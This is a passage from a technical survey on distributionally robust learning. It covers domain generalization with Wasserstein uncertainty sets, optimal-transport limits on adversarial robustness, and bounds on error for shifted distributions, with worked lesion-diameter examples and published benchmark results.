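| Robust method, initial radii | 74.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% | 40.2% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| Robust method, learned radii | 80.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% | 62.8% | 53.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, four domains pooled | 52.5% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, pooled with target data | 68.0% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 60.1% | 56.8% |
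| Nearest neighbours, domain a only | 92.9% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 76.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, domain d only | 8.3% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 24.7% |

Learning the radii improved accuracy at every level, by 28 points at level 4 but only 1.3 at level 6. The method outperformed pooling at every level, and outperformed pooling with labelled target data at every level except the last.

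The last row suggests why the initial sets were too large. An accuracy of 8.3% on a two-class task means that reversing every prediction would give 91.7%. Domain b also scored below 30% throughout, while domain c did almost as well as a. The relation between measurements and labels in two of the four training domains was therefore roughly the reverse of that in the target. A set that covers all four domains must allow the classes to swap distributions, and no fixed classifier can be reliable in both arrangements. Shrinking the radii can help by leaving some domains uncovered, but the training data do not indicate which ones resemble the target. The researchers recommend the method for this situation, where the best single domain is unknown. However, they tested only one target, and a target resembling b or d could have given different results.

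### Results on images

The 2022 experiments used three image datasets, holding out one domain at a time and averaging the results over five random samples. Besides VLCS, the datasets were PACS, which has seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Rotated MNIST, which here had the digits 1, 2 and 3 rotated by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees. Each training domain supplied 2 to 25 images per class.

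The strongest competing method was generally MLDG, which trains a model for new domains by repeatedly treating some training domains as unseen. The others were ordinary nearest neighbours, and MDA and CIDG, which look for features that vary little between domains.

With two training images per class, the robust method's accuracy exceeded MLDG's by 7% to 47% on VLCS, depending on the target, by 19% to 21% on PACS, and by 3% to 21% on Rotated MNIST. These figures appear to be relative, like those in the paper's ablation study, so an increase from 40% to 44% would count as 10%. With fewer than ten images per class, the method's average accuracy was at least 3.75% higher than any competitor's on each dataset.

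The method's advantage narrowed with more data. On VLCS, its lead over MLDG levelled off above ten images per class, and MLDG did better on PACS photographs at 15. On Rotated MNIST, almost all the methods, including ordinary nearest neighbours, reached similar accuracy by 25 images. The method still led on average on Rotated MNIST when the number of training images varied from class to class.

The experiments used more labelled data than the smallest training sets contained, because every training domain also supplied ten validation images per class for choosing settings such as $\delta$. That is five times as many as in the smallest training set. The test sets were small too, with 20 images per class.

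### Adapting to the test images

The robust method had another advantage over its competitors, because it adjusted to the unlabelled test images. It computes the cheapest transport plan from the whole batch of test images to the barycentre points, then scores class $k$ for test image $j$ by

$$\sum_i\gamma(j,i)\,P_k^*(x_i),$$

where $\gamma(j,i)$ is the probability moved from the image to point $i$ and $P_k^*$ is the least favourable distribution. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this step by replacing it with the nearest barycentre point.

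| Average accuracy, without → with adaptation | 5 images per class | 10 images | 15 images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 45.0% → 49.6% | 44.8% → 48.8% | 48.7% → 50.3% | 20% |
| PACS | 39.1% → 43.9% | 41.8% → 47.6% | 42.4% → 48.7% | 14% |
| Rotated MNIST | 59.1% → 66.4% | 61.5% → 68.6% | 60.8% → 69.3% | 33% |

With five images per class, adaptation raised average accuracy on VLCS by a relative 10%. This gain is larger than the method's minimum lead over its competitors, so adaptation may account for much of its advantage.

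With 15 images per class, adaptation raised accuracy from 25.1% to 46.2% on sketches but lowered it from 67.0% to 56.4% on Caltech-101. Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptation helps most when the target differs greatly from the training domains.

The test sets also suited this procedure because their classes were equally common, which made a correct matching possible. Every barycentre point must receive the same share of the test images, and every class has the same number of points, so each class receives an equal share of the images. In a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, the plan would still have to match half of the images to melanoma points. At least 45 of every 100 images would then be benign lesions matched to the wrong class, although the votes might still classify some of them correctly.

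### The bound on target error

The 2022 paper also bounds the error in the new domain. It assumes two equally common classes and a classifier whose class probabilities change by at most $M$ per unit of distance. Let $\mu_b$ be the distribution of the barycentre inputs and $\mu_t$ that of the target inputs. Then

$$\epsilon_t(\phi)\le\epsilon_b(\phi)+2M\,W_1(\mu_b,\mu_t)+\lambda,$$

where $\epsilon_b$ and $\epsilon_t$ are the error rates on the two distributions, and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of these errors that any equally smooth classifier can achieve.

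If $M$ is 0.5 per mm and the inputs shift by 0.1 mm, the middle term adds 10 percentage points. The bound holds even if the target is outside the uncertainty set, and it contains neither the radii nor $\delta$. But $\lambda$ depends on the target's labels, which are unknown. If the inputs stay the same and the labels are reversed, as they nearly were between some of the battery datasets, the middle term is zero and $\lambda$ is 1, so the bound is useless.

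Wang and colleagues present test-time adaptation as a way to reduce the middle term. It does so by moving the test inputs closer to the barycentre points, but it can increase $\lambda$ if it matches images to the wrong class. *Barycentric-alignment and Reconstruction Loss Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2021) criticizes earlier methods for ignoring a term that depends on both the learned features and the target's unknown labelling. It derives a bound that has no such term but includes a loss for reconstructing inputs from their features.

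A finite-sample version of the 2022 bound is even harder to use. With 512 features, the smallest set in the experiments, 95% confidence requires a sample size of at least a constant times $20^{514}$, which has more than 660 digits.

### Later approaches

The image experiments used features from older networks, such as AlexNet and DeCAF. More recent methods often start from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, as in *Domain-adaptive Class Prototype Learning for Domain Generalization* by Wang, Xu and colleagues. Better features could put the classes farther apart relative to the differences between domains, so the VLCS overlap may not persist.

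Other researchers have made the sets smaller. *Moderately Distributional Exploration for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that a set large enough to include an unknown domain often leads to low-confidence predictions. Its method explores only changes that should not affect the label. If it identified brightness as such a change, it would avoid the overlap in the brightness example. In *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use knowledge from other data sources to choose directions in which to limit movement.

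*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to combine several domains. A ball around a barycentre depends on a well-chosen centre and radius. The set of all mixtures, as in group DRO, offers little control over how conservative it is. An intersection of balls around the individual domains can be smaller, but it requires a radius for each domain, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of domains.

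Their alternative treats the domains as random draws from a distribution over distributions. It represents each domain by its average in a space of kernel features and fits a ball around these averages, whose size one setting controls. Their guarantee covers a new domain drawn from the same distribution as the training domains, even if each domain has only a limited sample. They tested it on inventory and investment decisions, not on separating classes. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) likewise separates error caused by few examples per domain from error caused by few domains.

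Unlabelled images from the new domain, if available, can determine the centre of the set. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) draw a small Wasserstein ball around the target inputs and combine it with mixtures of the training domains' labelling rules. This extends conditional group DRO by letting the inputs vary and limiting how far the mixture can move from a reference mixture. In their experiments, the reference weights all domains equally. The method outperformed existing ones on digits and on datasets with spurious correlations, especially when target images were scarce. But if the domains contradicted each other as much as the four battery datasets do, an equal mixture would give both labels a probability near 50%.

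A classifier can also return more than one label. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) train models to output a small set of labels that meets a chosen performance standard in as many unseen domains as possible. If the uncertainty sets for dogs and birds overlap but both are separate from the set for cars, such a model can reliably rule out "car" without choosing between "dog" and "bird".

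## Separation when every input may move a bounded distance

When every input may move by up to $\beta$, as in adversarial training, how far apart the classes must be depends on the distances between individual examples. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that a classifier's worst-case error in this setting equals its worst-case error over order-infinity Wasserstein balls of radius $\beta$ around the class-conditional distributions. The results below therefore apply to both settings.

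### Pairs that no classifier can tell apart

Suppose two examples from different classes are at most $2\beta$ apart. Both can move to the point halfway between them, where a classifier must choose one label, so it gets at most one of the two right. Call such a pair *confusable*. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this observation into an exact limit. If the two classes are equally common, the lowest worst-case error rate of any classifier is

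$$\frac12\,\sup_{\pi}\;\Pr_{(x_1,x_2)\sim\pi}\big(\|x_1-x_2\|\le2\beta\big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the inputs of class 1 with those of class 2. In words, it is half the largest share of pairs that can be confusable at once.

No classifier can have a lower error, because it must make at least one mistake on each confusable pair. The harder half of the proof shows that some classifier reaches the limit. For a finite set of examples, this follows from a classical theorem about matchings in graphs. Pydi and Jog give a simpler proof of the general result. If a model can represent only some classifiers, such as linear ones, the formula is still a lower bound on its error.

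The earlier training data has benign lesions of 2, 3, 4 and 6 mm and melanomas of 4.5, 6.5, 7 and 8 mm. If each diameter can change by up to 0.5 mm, the 4 mm benign lesion is confusable with the 4.5 mm melanoma, and the 6 mm benign lesion with the melanomas of 6.5 and 7 mm. Each lesion can belong to only one pair, so at most two of the four pairs are confusable, and the lowest possible error is half of 2/4, or 25%. A threshold of 5 mm achieves this error, because it misclassifies two of the eight lesions and no permitted change makes it misclassify any of the other six.

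Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for classes 3 and 7 of three image datasets, using 2,000 training images per class. They measured the Euclidean distance between every two images of different classes, marked the pairs within $2\beta$ as confusable, and ran a matching algorithm to find the largest set of confusable pairs in which no image appears twice. They then attacked adversarially trained networks with the same $\beta$.

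The networks' error was above the limit, and the gap widened as $\beta$ grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond $\beta=3.8$ on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 had the lowest threshold even though its classes were the farthest apart, and it needed a much larger $\beta$ than the other two before even the best classifier could do no better than guess.

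The true gap between the networks and the limit for these images may be larger, because stronger attacks could find more errors. The limit for new images may also be higher than the calculated one, because a sample of 2,000 images per class can miss close pairs and so, on average, makes the classes look easier to separate than they are.

### The gap between Gaussian classes

Suppose both classes are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and their means are $\Delta$ apart. Place the boundary halfway between the means. An input is safe only if it starts more than $\beta$ from the boundary on the correct side, so the worst-case error is the probability that it lies at least $\Delta/2-\beta$ from its mean in the direction of the boundary:

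$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta/2-\beta}{\sigma}\right).$$

No other classifier does better. An adversary can shift every input in each class by $\beta$ towards the other class, which leaves two Gaussian classes with means $\Delta-2\beta$ apart. The lowest possible error on those classes equals the expression above. To keep the error at or below a target $\delta$ under 50%, the gap must therefore satisfy

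$$\Delta\;\ge\;2\beta+2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

For the lesion classes with means of 3 and 9 mm and standard deviations of 1 mm:

| Every diameter may change by | Lowest worst-case error | Gap needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.13% | 4.7 mm |
| 0.5 mm | 0.62% | 5.7 mm |
| 1 mm | 2.3% | 6.7 mm |
| 2 mm | 15.9% | 8.7 mm |
| 3 mm | 50% | 10.7 mm |

Movement adds $2\beta$ to the required gap, regardless of the target error. This is much less than the separation needed under an order-1 average limit, where the required distance between two single-point classes was the radius divided by the target error.

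The formula assumes that the movement limit and the spread are each the same in every direction. Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the general case, in which the adversary uses the permitted movement to bring the means as close together as possible relative to the spread. The result can be very different when the limit applies to each measurement separately.

Suppose the class means differ by 4 units in one measurement and by 0.6 units in each of 100 others, all independent with a standard deviation of 1. Without movement, the best classifier combines all 101 measurements and has an error of 0.016%. If an adversary can move each input a Euclidean distance of up to 0.3, the lowest possible error rises to only 0.047%. But if the adversary can change every measurement by up to 0.3, it can erase all 100 of the small differences, and the lowest possible error is 4.5%.

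The best classifier against this adversary ignores the 100 weak measurements. Its error on unaltered inputs is 2.3%, compared with 0.016% for the ordinary classifier, so robustness lowers accuracy here even with unlimited training data.

### Distances in image datasets

Gaussian classes overlap however far apart their means are, but if real classes have a gap between them, a classifier may be able to avoid this trade-off. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call classes *r-separated* if every two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They measured the smallest distance between images from different classes in four datasets, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

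| Dataset | Usual movement limit | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

A ratio above 2 rules out confusable pairs. Three of the datasets have ratios of about 3 to 7, the range Yang and colleagues give in their summary, and Restricted ImageNet has a much higher ratio. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

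Some datasets are less well separated. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* that the smallest training distance in CIFAR-100 is 0.067, just over twice the usual limit of 0.031.

The measurements depend on which images are in the dataset, and adding images can reduce the smallest distance but not increase it. They also concern very small changes. Half the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.106, or 27 of the 255 brightness levels, and a different exposure could easily change many pixels by more than that.

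### Why a robust classifier may exist but not be learned

If classes are more than $2r$ apart, choosing the class with the nearest possible input classifies every input correctly, even after it moves by up to $r$. The moved input is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class. The same rule can come from a function whose class scores each change by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such data. The Gaussian example does not contradict this, because its classes have no minimum distance between them.

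However, the rule requires knowing every possible input of each class, and a learner has only a sample. Replacing the possible inputs with the training images gives an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. Park and colleagues tested one with the same pixel distance, and it misclassified about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images and 21% of MNIST's. (The paper heads this column "test accuracy", but the figures must be error rates, since the one for CIFAR-100 is 95%.)

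Together, the two sets of measurements show how little the separation helps a learner. For 82% of CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image belongs to a different class. Training images of a different class are always at least 0.220 away from a test image, so these test images are at least 0.220 away from every training image. A classifier could therefore be correct everywhere within 0.106 of every training image and still misclassify all of these test images.

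A learner may also need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Bhagoji and colleagues study Gaussian classes whose means the learner must estimate, and derive the exact lowest error after $n$ training examples. Schmidt and others had earlier studied a low-noise version of this problem in $d$ dimensions. They showed that when every coordinate may change by $\beta$, the learner needs between constant multiples of $\beta^2d/\log d$ and $\beta^2d$ examples. Computation can be another obstacle. Bubeck and others constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but cannot be found by any efficient algorithm in the broad class that learns from statistical queries about the data.

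In their own experiments, Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two weaknesses of training. First, some methods produce networks whose outputs change too sharply near the data. Second, adversarial training and two related methods, TRADES and robust self-training, produced the smoothest and most robust networks, but these networks did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training and improved their test accuracy both with and without attacks. This supports the view that poor generalization accounts for some of the lost accuracy, but it does not show that training can recover all of it.

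### Equal distances, different robustness

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested whether distance between classes determines robustness by comparing versions of MNIST in which that distance was equal. One version blurred the edges of the digits, and another rounded every pixel to black or white. The researchers reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white versions until their distance between classes, summarized over the whole dataset, matched that of the blurred version. They then trained and attacked a network on each version, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3.

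| Distance between classes | Blurred | Original, lower contrast | Black and white, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The percentages measure the networks' resilience to the attack. At a distance of 7.12, the failure rate was 8.7% for the blurred digits, about six times the 1.4% for the black-and-white ones.

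Part of the explanation may be that distance and attack size were measured differently. The distance of 7 must combine differences across many pixels, because a single pixel can differ by at most 1, whereas the attack limited the change to each pixel separately. In the black-and-white images at that distance, any two pixels that differ do so by 0.82. Moving both images by 0.3 per pixel closes a gap of at most 0.6, so the attack cannot make two different images coincide. Blurring creates intermediate greys, whose smaller differences are easier to erase, like the 100 weak measurements in the Gaussian example. Ding and colleagues found no complete explanation. They tested whether the black-and-white images were safer because pixels at the ends of the brightness scale have less room to move, but removing that restriction from the attack did not produce the expected change.

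The effect also appears in CIFAR-10, where pushing pixel values towards black and white raised accuracy under attack from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Changing the images' brightness curve also affected robustness considerably but hardly changed ordinary accuracy. A result from one camera or exposure may therefore be a poor guide to how robust the same training method will be with another.

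The smallest distance between classes was also a poor guide to how far to move inputs during training. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) added uniform random noise to training and test data instead of searching for the worst change. They expected accuracy to fall once the training noise exceeded half the smallest distance between classes, because noisy inputs from different classes could then overlap.

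On a two-dimensional dataset, half the smallest distance between classes was 0.0040, but the best training noise was 0.007, nearly twice as large, which reduced the error on clean data from 0.47% to 0.22%. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance was 0.106, and the highest accuracy came from noise of 0.01 to 0.02, less than a fifth of that. Noise of 0.01 raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 91.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant over 20 runs. Noise of 0.106 lowered it to 86.1%.

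The smallest distance depends on a single pair of examples, which may be unusual. Siedel and colleagues suggest that most points in the two-dimensional dataset were farther from the other class than that, so larger noise did little harm. For CIFAR-10, they suspect that it is hard to train a network to withstand such large noise in thousands of dimensions.

### Separation compared with distance within a class

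A test image can be far from every other class but even farther from the training images of its own class. Park and colleagues therefore argue that separation is not enough. They call data *aligned* if the smallest distance between classes exceeds the largest distance within any class. A nearest-neighbour classifier then makes no errors, because every example of the correct class is closer to the test image than any example of another class.

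None of the five image datasets measured is aligned in pixel space. The largest distance within a class was 1.0 in every dataset, while the smallest distance between classes ranged from 0.067 to 0.737. Two images in a class are at distance 1.0 if even one pixel is black in the first and white in the second, so a dataset of photographs could hardly be aligned.

They then measured distances in the last hidden layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, adding up the differences over all features:

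| Training method | Smallest distance between classes | Largest distance within a class | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 23.5 | 92.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 22.7 | 83.8% | 49.2% |
| TRADES, weaker setting | 1.8 | 22.0 | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| TRADES, stronger setting | 1.5 | 22.7 | 80.8% | 51.2% |

The largest distance within a class was 12 to 23 times the smallest distance between classes, yet the ordinary network was 93% accurate. So alignment is far from necessary for accuracy, although it is sufficient. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs only one close example of the right class, however far away the other examples of that class are. Two long, parallel classes can be easy to separate even if each is much longer than the gap between them.

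Local distances were more informative. A nearest-neighbour classifier using these features came within 3 percentage points of each network's accuracy, with or without attacks. In the ordinary network, distances to other classes ranged from 1.4 to 9.0 for unaltered test images but only from 0.9 to 1.8 for attacked ones. The attacks had moved the images' features very close to the training examples of another class.

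Park and colleagues' training method pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, using images altered to disrupt this arrangement as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, it achieved 91.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 52.1% under a strong combination of attacks, compared with 80.4% and 49.6% for the most robust alternative tested. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on unaltered images was 8.9 points lower than that of a network without adversarial training. The results suggest that arranging features by class helps, but the method also changes the loss and how the network processes each image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separation.

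### Errors in the features and drift within classes

Learned features introduce another source of error, since the network may represent an input imperfectly. Tan, Yu and Yang (2026), in *PatchGen*, give a condition under which classes stay apart despite this. Their method tries to identify the parts of an image that determine its label. Suppose an ideal representation of those parts places every image within $r$ of its class centre, the centres are at least $\gamma$ apart, and the learned representation differs from the ideal one by at most $\eta$. Two images from different classes are then at least

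$$\gamma-2(r+\eta)$$

apart in the learned representation, by the triangle inequality. The classes stay disjoint whenever $\gamma>2(r+\eta)$.

For example, with $\gamma=10$, $r=3$ and $\eta=1$, the learned classes are at least 2 units apart. If a shift can also move every feature vector by up to $\beta$, then by the same reasoning we need $\gamma>2(r+\eta+\beta)$. This condition resembles the Gaussian formula, but it uses a fixed class radius instead of the product of the spread and a normal quantile.

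Tan and colleagues assume this arrangement of the classes without measuring it, and the condition may be hard to meet in practice. In Park and colleagues' ordinary network, two images of the same class were 23.5 apart, so $r$ would be at least 11.7, and the centres would have to be more than 23.5 apart even with no representation error.

A bound on averages is less sensitive to such extreme examples. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, want to detect when unstable behaviour has become too common in a system such as a power grid, using only its operating conditions. They learn a representation of those conditions in which stable cases follow a distribution $R_0$ and unstable cases follow $R_1$. If the share of unstable cases changes from $q$ to $p$ and nothing else changes, the overall distribution moves by

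$$|p-q|\,D(R_0,R_1),$$

where $D$ can be the total variation distance, among others. Now suppose $R_0$ and $R_1$ themselves drift by at most $\varepsilon$. The overall distribution then moves by at most a further $\varepsilon$, so drift can look like a change of up to $\varepsilon/D(R_0,R_1)$ in the share of unstable cases. The harm is proportional to the drift divided by the separation of the classes.

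A drift of 0.02 can thus distort the apparent share by 2.5 percentage points if the separation is 0.8, and by 10 points if it is 0.2. If the tolerated share is 10%, then with enough data the test is certain to detect shares above 12.5% in the first case but only above 20% in the second. Zheng and colleagues show that raising the alarm threshold by $\varepsilon$ prevents drift from causing extra false alarms, but this doubles the margin above the tolerated share, which raises the two detection limits to 15% and 30%.

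In a simulated mass and spring with drift of known size, the test's decisions stayed correct until the drift reached roughly the size the theory predicts. The bound applies to how common unstable cases are, not to a classifier's error on individual cases, although both problems become harder when drift is large compared with the distance between the classes.

### How concentrated the classes must be

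The pairing theorem gives the lowest possible error for two classes, but not the shape the classes must have. Pal and others (2023, 2024) looked for conditions on the shape, and *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) restates and extends those conditions. A classifier is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-robust if movements of up to $\varepsilon$ can make it misclassify at most a fraction $\delta$ of the examples, including any it already gets wrong.

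The first condition is sufficient for such a classifier to exist. It requires each class to have a core that contains at least a fraction $1-\delta+\rho$ of its examples, with at most a fraction $\rho$ of the class within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' cores. With $\delta=5\%$ and $\rho=1\%$, each core must contain at least 96% of its class. Removing the examples that are too close to other cores leaves at least $1-\delta$ of each class, and the remaining cores are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Their $\varepsilon$-neighbourhoods therefore do not overlap, so a classifier can give each neighbourhood its own label. The condition applies to any number of classes and allows a few examples to be arbitrarily close to another class.

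The second condition is necessary. If an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-robust classifier exists, at least one class must have a fraction $1-\delta$ of its examples in a set of small volume, because the set and a margin of width $\varepsilon$ around it must both fit inside the region that the classifier assigns to that class. In high dimensions, the margin takes up most of the space. Suppose the region has volume 1 and every coordinate may change by 0.1 in either direction. The set has a volume of at most $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, in ten dimensions, and about two ten-billionths in 100 dimensions.

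Classifiers therefore cannot be robust on data that fill the space evenly. Ding and colleagues consider ten equally common classes spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1. For any classifier that is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, moving inputs a Euclidean distance of 0.5 is enough to cause errors on at least 94% of the examples, in any number of dimensions. This result does not rule out robust image classifiers, because real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. For black-and-white MNIST, Ding and colleagues trained a network with a provable error of at most 3% when every pixel may change by up to 0.3.

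Chu's necessary and sufficient condition for a particular classifier to be robust is that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the training examples can move anywhere within $\varepsilon$ and remain in the region that the classifier assigns to their class. This nearly restates the definition, so it gives little insight into which datasets allow a robust classifier. Its advantages are that it applies directly to training data and works for measures of movement that violate the triangle inequality.

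Chu also connects this kind of robustness to the worst-case risk over Wasserstein balls of other orders. The method records how much the loss can rise when an example moves by at most a given distance, and uses these curves to bound the worst-case risk from both sides. For error rates with fixed labels and an order-$p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the bounds depend on each example's distance $d_i$ to the decision boundary. If the classifier gets every training example right and none lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, they become

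$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{d_i}\right)^p\;\le\;\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\min_i d_i}\right)^p.$$

For the ten lesions between 0.5 and 5 mm from the boundary, an order-1 radius of 0.3 mm gives a lower bound of 17.6% and an upper bound of 60%, while the exact value is 30%. The upper bound is loose because it treats every lesion as being as close to the boundary as the nearest one.

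## What can be guaranteed outside the set

The worst-case risk bounds a model's deployment loss only if the deployment distribution lies in the uncertainty set. If it lies slightly outside, the loss may exceed the bound by an amount that depends on how fast the loss can rise as the data change.

### A margin for the extra distance

A model's loss is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if moving an example a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$. The model's expected losses under two distributions then differ by at most $L$ times the order-1 Wasserstein distance between them. This is because the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and each move changes the loss by at most $L$ times its length.

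Now let the set be an order-1 ball of radius $r$, and let the deployment distribution $Q^\star$ lie at distance $r+s$ from the centre $\hat P$. Mix the two distributions, with weight $r/(r+s)$ on $Q^\star$ and the rest on $\hat P$. Turning the centre into this mixture costs at most $r$, so the mixture is in the set. Turning the mixture into $Q^\star$ costs at most the remaining $s$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q^\star}[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]+L\,s.$$

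For the linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$ and hinge loss, $L$ is 5. With a radius of 0.1, its worst-case risk is the training loss plus 0.5. If the deployment distribution is at distance 0.3, the extra 0.2 raises the bound by 1.0, to 1.5 above the training loss.

The uncertainty set does not change this figure, since $L$ times the whole distance is also 1.5. For linear models like this one, the radius matters only during training, when a larger radius favours smaller weights and so a smaller $L$. For a neural network, the worst-case risk may be well below the training loss plus $Lr$. In that case, starting from the worst-case risk gives a better bound, if it can be computed.

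### Error rates and changed labels

The argument fails for the 0-1 loss, which has no finite $L$ because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Suppose every benign lesion measures 5.5 mm and a classifier labels lesions of 6 mm or more as melanoma. If each diameter may change by up to 0.49 mm, the worst-case error on benign lesions is zero. If a camera adds 0.5 mm, which is 0.01 mm over the limit, the error rises to 100%.

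One remedy is to bound the expected hinge loss instead, which also bounds the error rate because the hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong. But a hinge loss bound of 1.5 doesn't limit the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

For an order-1 ball, duality provides a better remedy. Every price $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk at every radius, and the bound rises by $\lambda$ per unit of radius. The best price at radius $r$, $\lambda^*$, can therefore replace $L$:

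$$\mathbb{E}_{Q^\star}[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]+\lambda^*s.$$

For the ten lesions that lie 0.5 to 5 mm from the boundary, the worst-case error at a radius of 0.3 mm is 30%, and the bound rises by 50 percentage points per mm beyond that radius. At a distance of 0.6 mm the bound is 45%, close to the exact worst case of 44%.

A change in the labelling rule is a more basic problem. If every label is reversed and the inputs stay the same, the distance between the two input distributions is zero, so no bound based only on the inputs can cover the extra errors. A Wasserstein distance that includes labels reflects the change, but if it treats different labels as infinitely far apart, both the distance to the new distribution and the bound are infinite.

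Total variation distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels handles this better. If two distributions are at total variation distance $s$, any classifier's error rates on them differ by at most $s$. If a new clinic labels 10% of images differently and nothing else changes, the error rate rises by at most 10 percentage points. But measuring this distance requires labels from the new clinic, and a camera that adds 0.1 mm to every diameter can make the distance as large as 1.

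### Choosing an acceptable loss instead of a radius

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from the loss that a user is willing to accept. The user sets a target $\tau$, and the method looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\qquad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

The smallest $k$ that satisfies the condition is the *fragility* of the solution, the rate at which its loss may grow with distance from the training distribution. The condition covers all distributions, so there is no radius to choose. On the training data, where the distance is zero, it requires a loss of at most $\tau$. The target $\tau$ therefore cannot be lower than ERM's training loss, and a common choice is a fixed percentage above it.

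The condition reduces to a search over each example, as in Wasserstein DRO:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-k\,c(z,z_i)\big]\le\tau.$$

The fragility $k$ plays the same role as the penalty $\lambda$. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) proves that it never exceeds $L$. At $k=L$, moving a training point never raises the loss by more than the penalty for moving it, so the left side equals the training loss and ERM's solution meets the condition.

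For the ten lesions, a target error of 10% gives a fragility of 0.67 per mm. The nearest lesion contributes $1-0.5\times0.67=0.67$ and the next contributes 0.33, for a total of 1, or an average of 10% over the ten lesions. Raising the target error to 20% lowers the fragility to 0.4 per mm.

| Distance from the training data | Exact worst-case error | Bound with a 10% target | Bound with a 20% target |
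|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.3 mm | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| 0.6 mm | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| 1.2 mm | 64% | 90% | 68% |

Each bound is a straight line that touches the curve of worst-case errors at a point determined by the target. Robust satisficing thus does not require choosing a radius before training, but a numerical guarantee for a new clinic still requires knowing how far its data are from the training data.

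Robust satisficing may also produce the same model as DRO. For a linear model with a Lipschitz loss, fragility is proportional to the norm of the weights. Robust satisficing finds the smallest weights that keep the training loss within the target, while DRO minimizes the training loss plus a penalty on the weights. Li, Xu and Zhan show that for each target, there is a DRO radius that gives the same weights.

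They tested this in a regression with true coefficients of 2 and −1. At deployment, the inputs kept their distribution but both coefficients moved towards zero. Robust satisficing performed about as well as ERM for small shifts and almost always better for large ones. This shift suited the method because its penalty on the weights also pulls coefficients towards zero. Larger coefficients at deployment could have reversed the result. The theorem does not explain the success, because the distance used in the experiment did not allow the outcome to move, so the shifted distributions were infinitely far from the training data.

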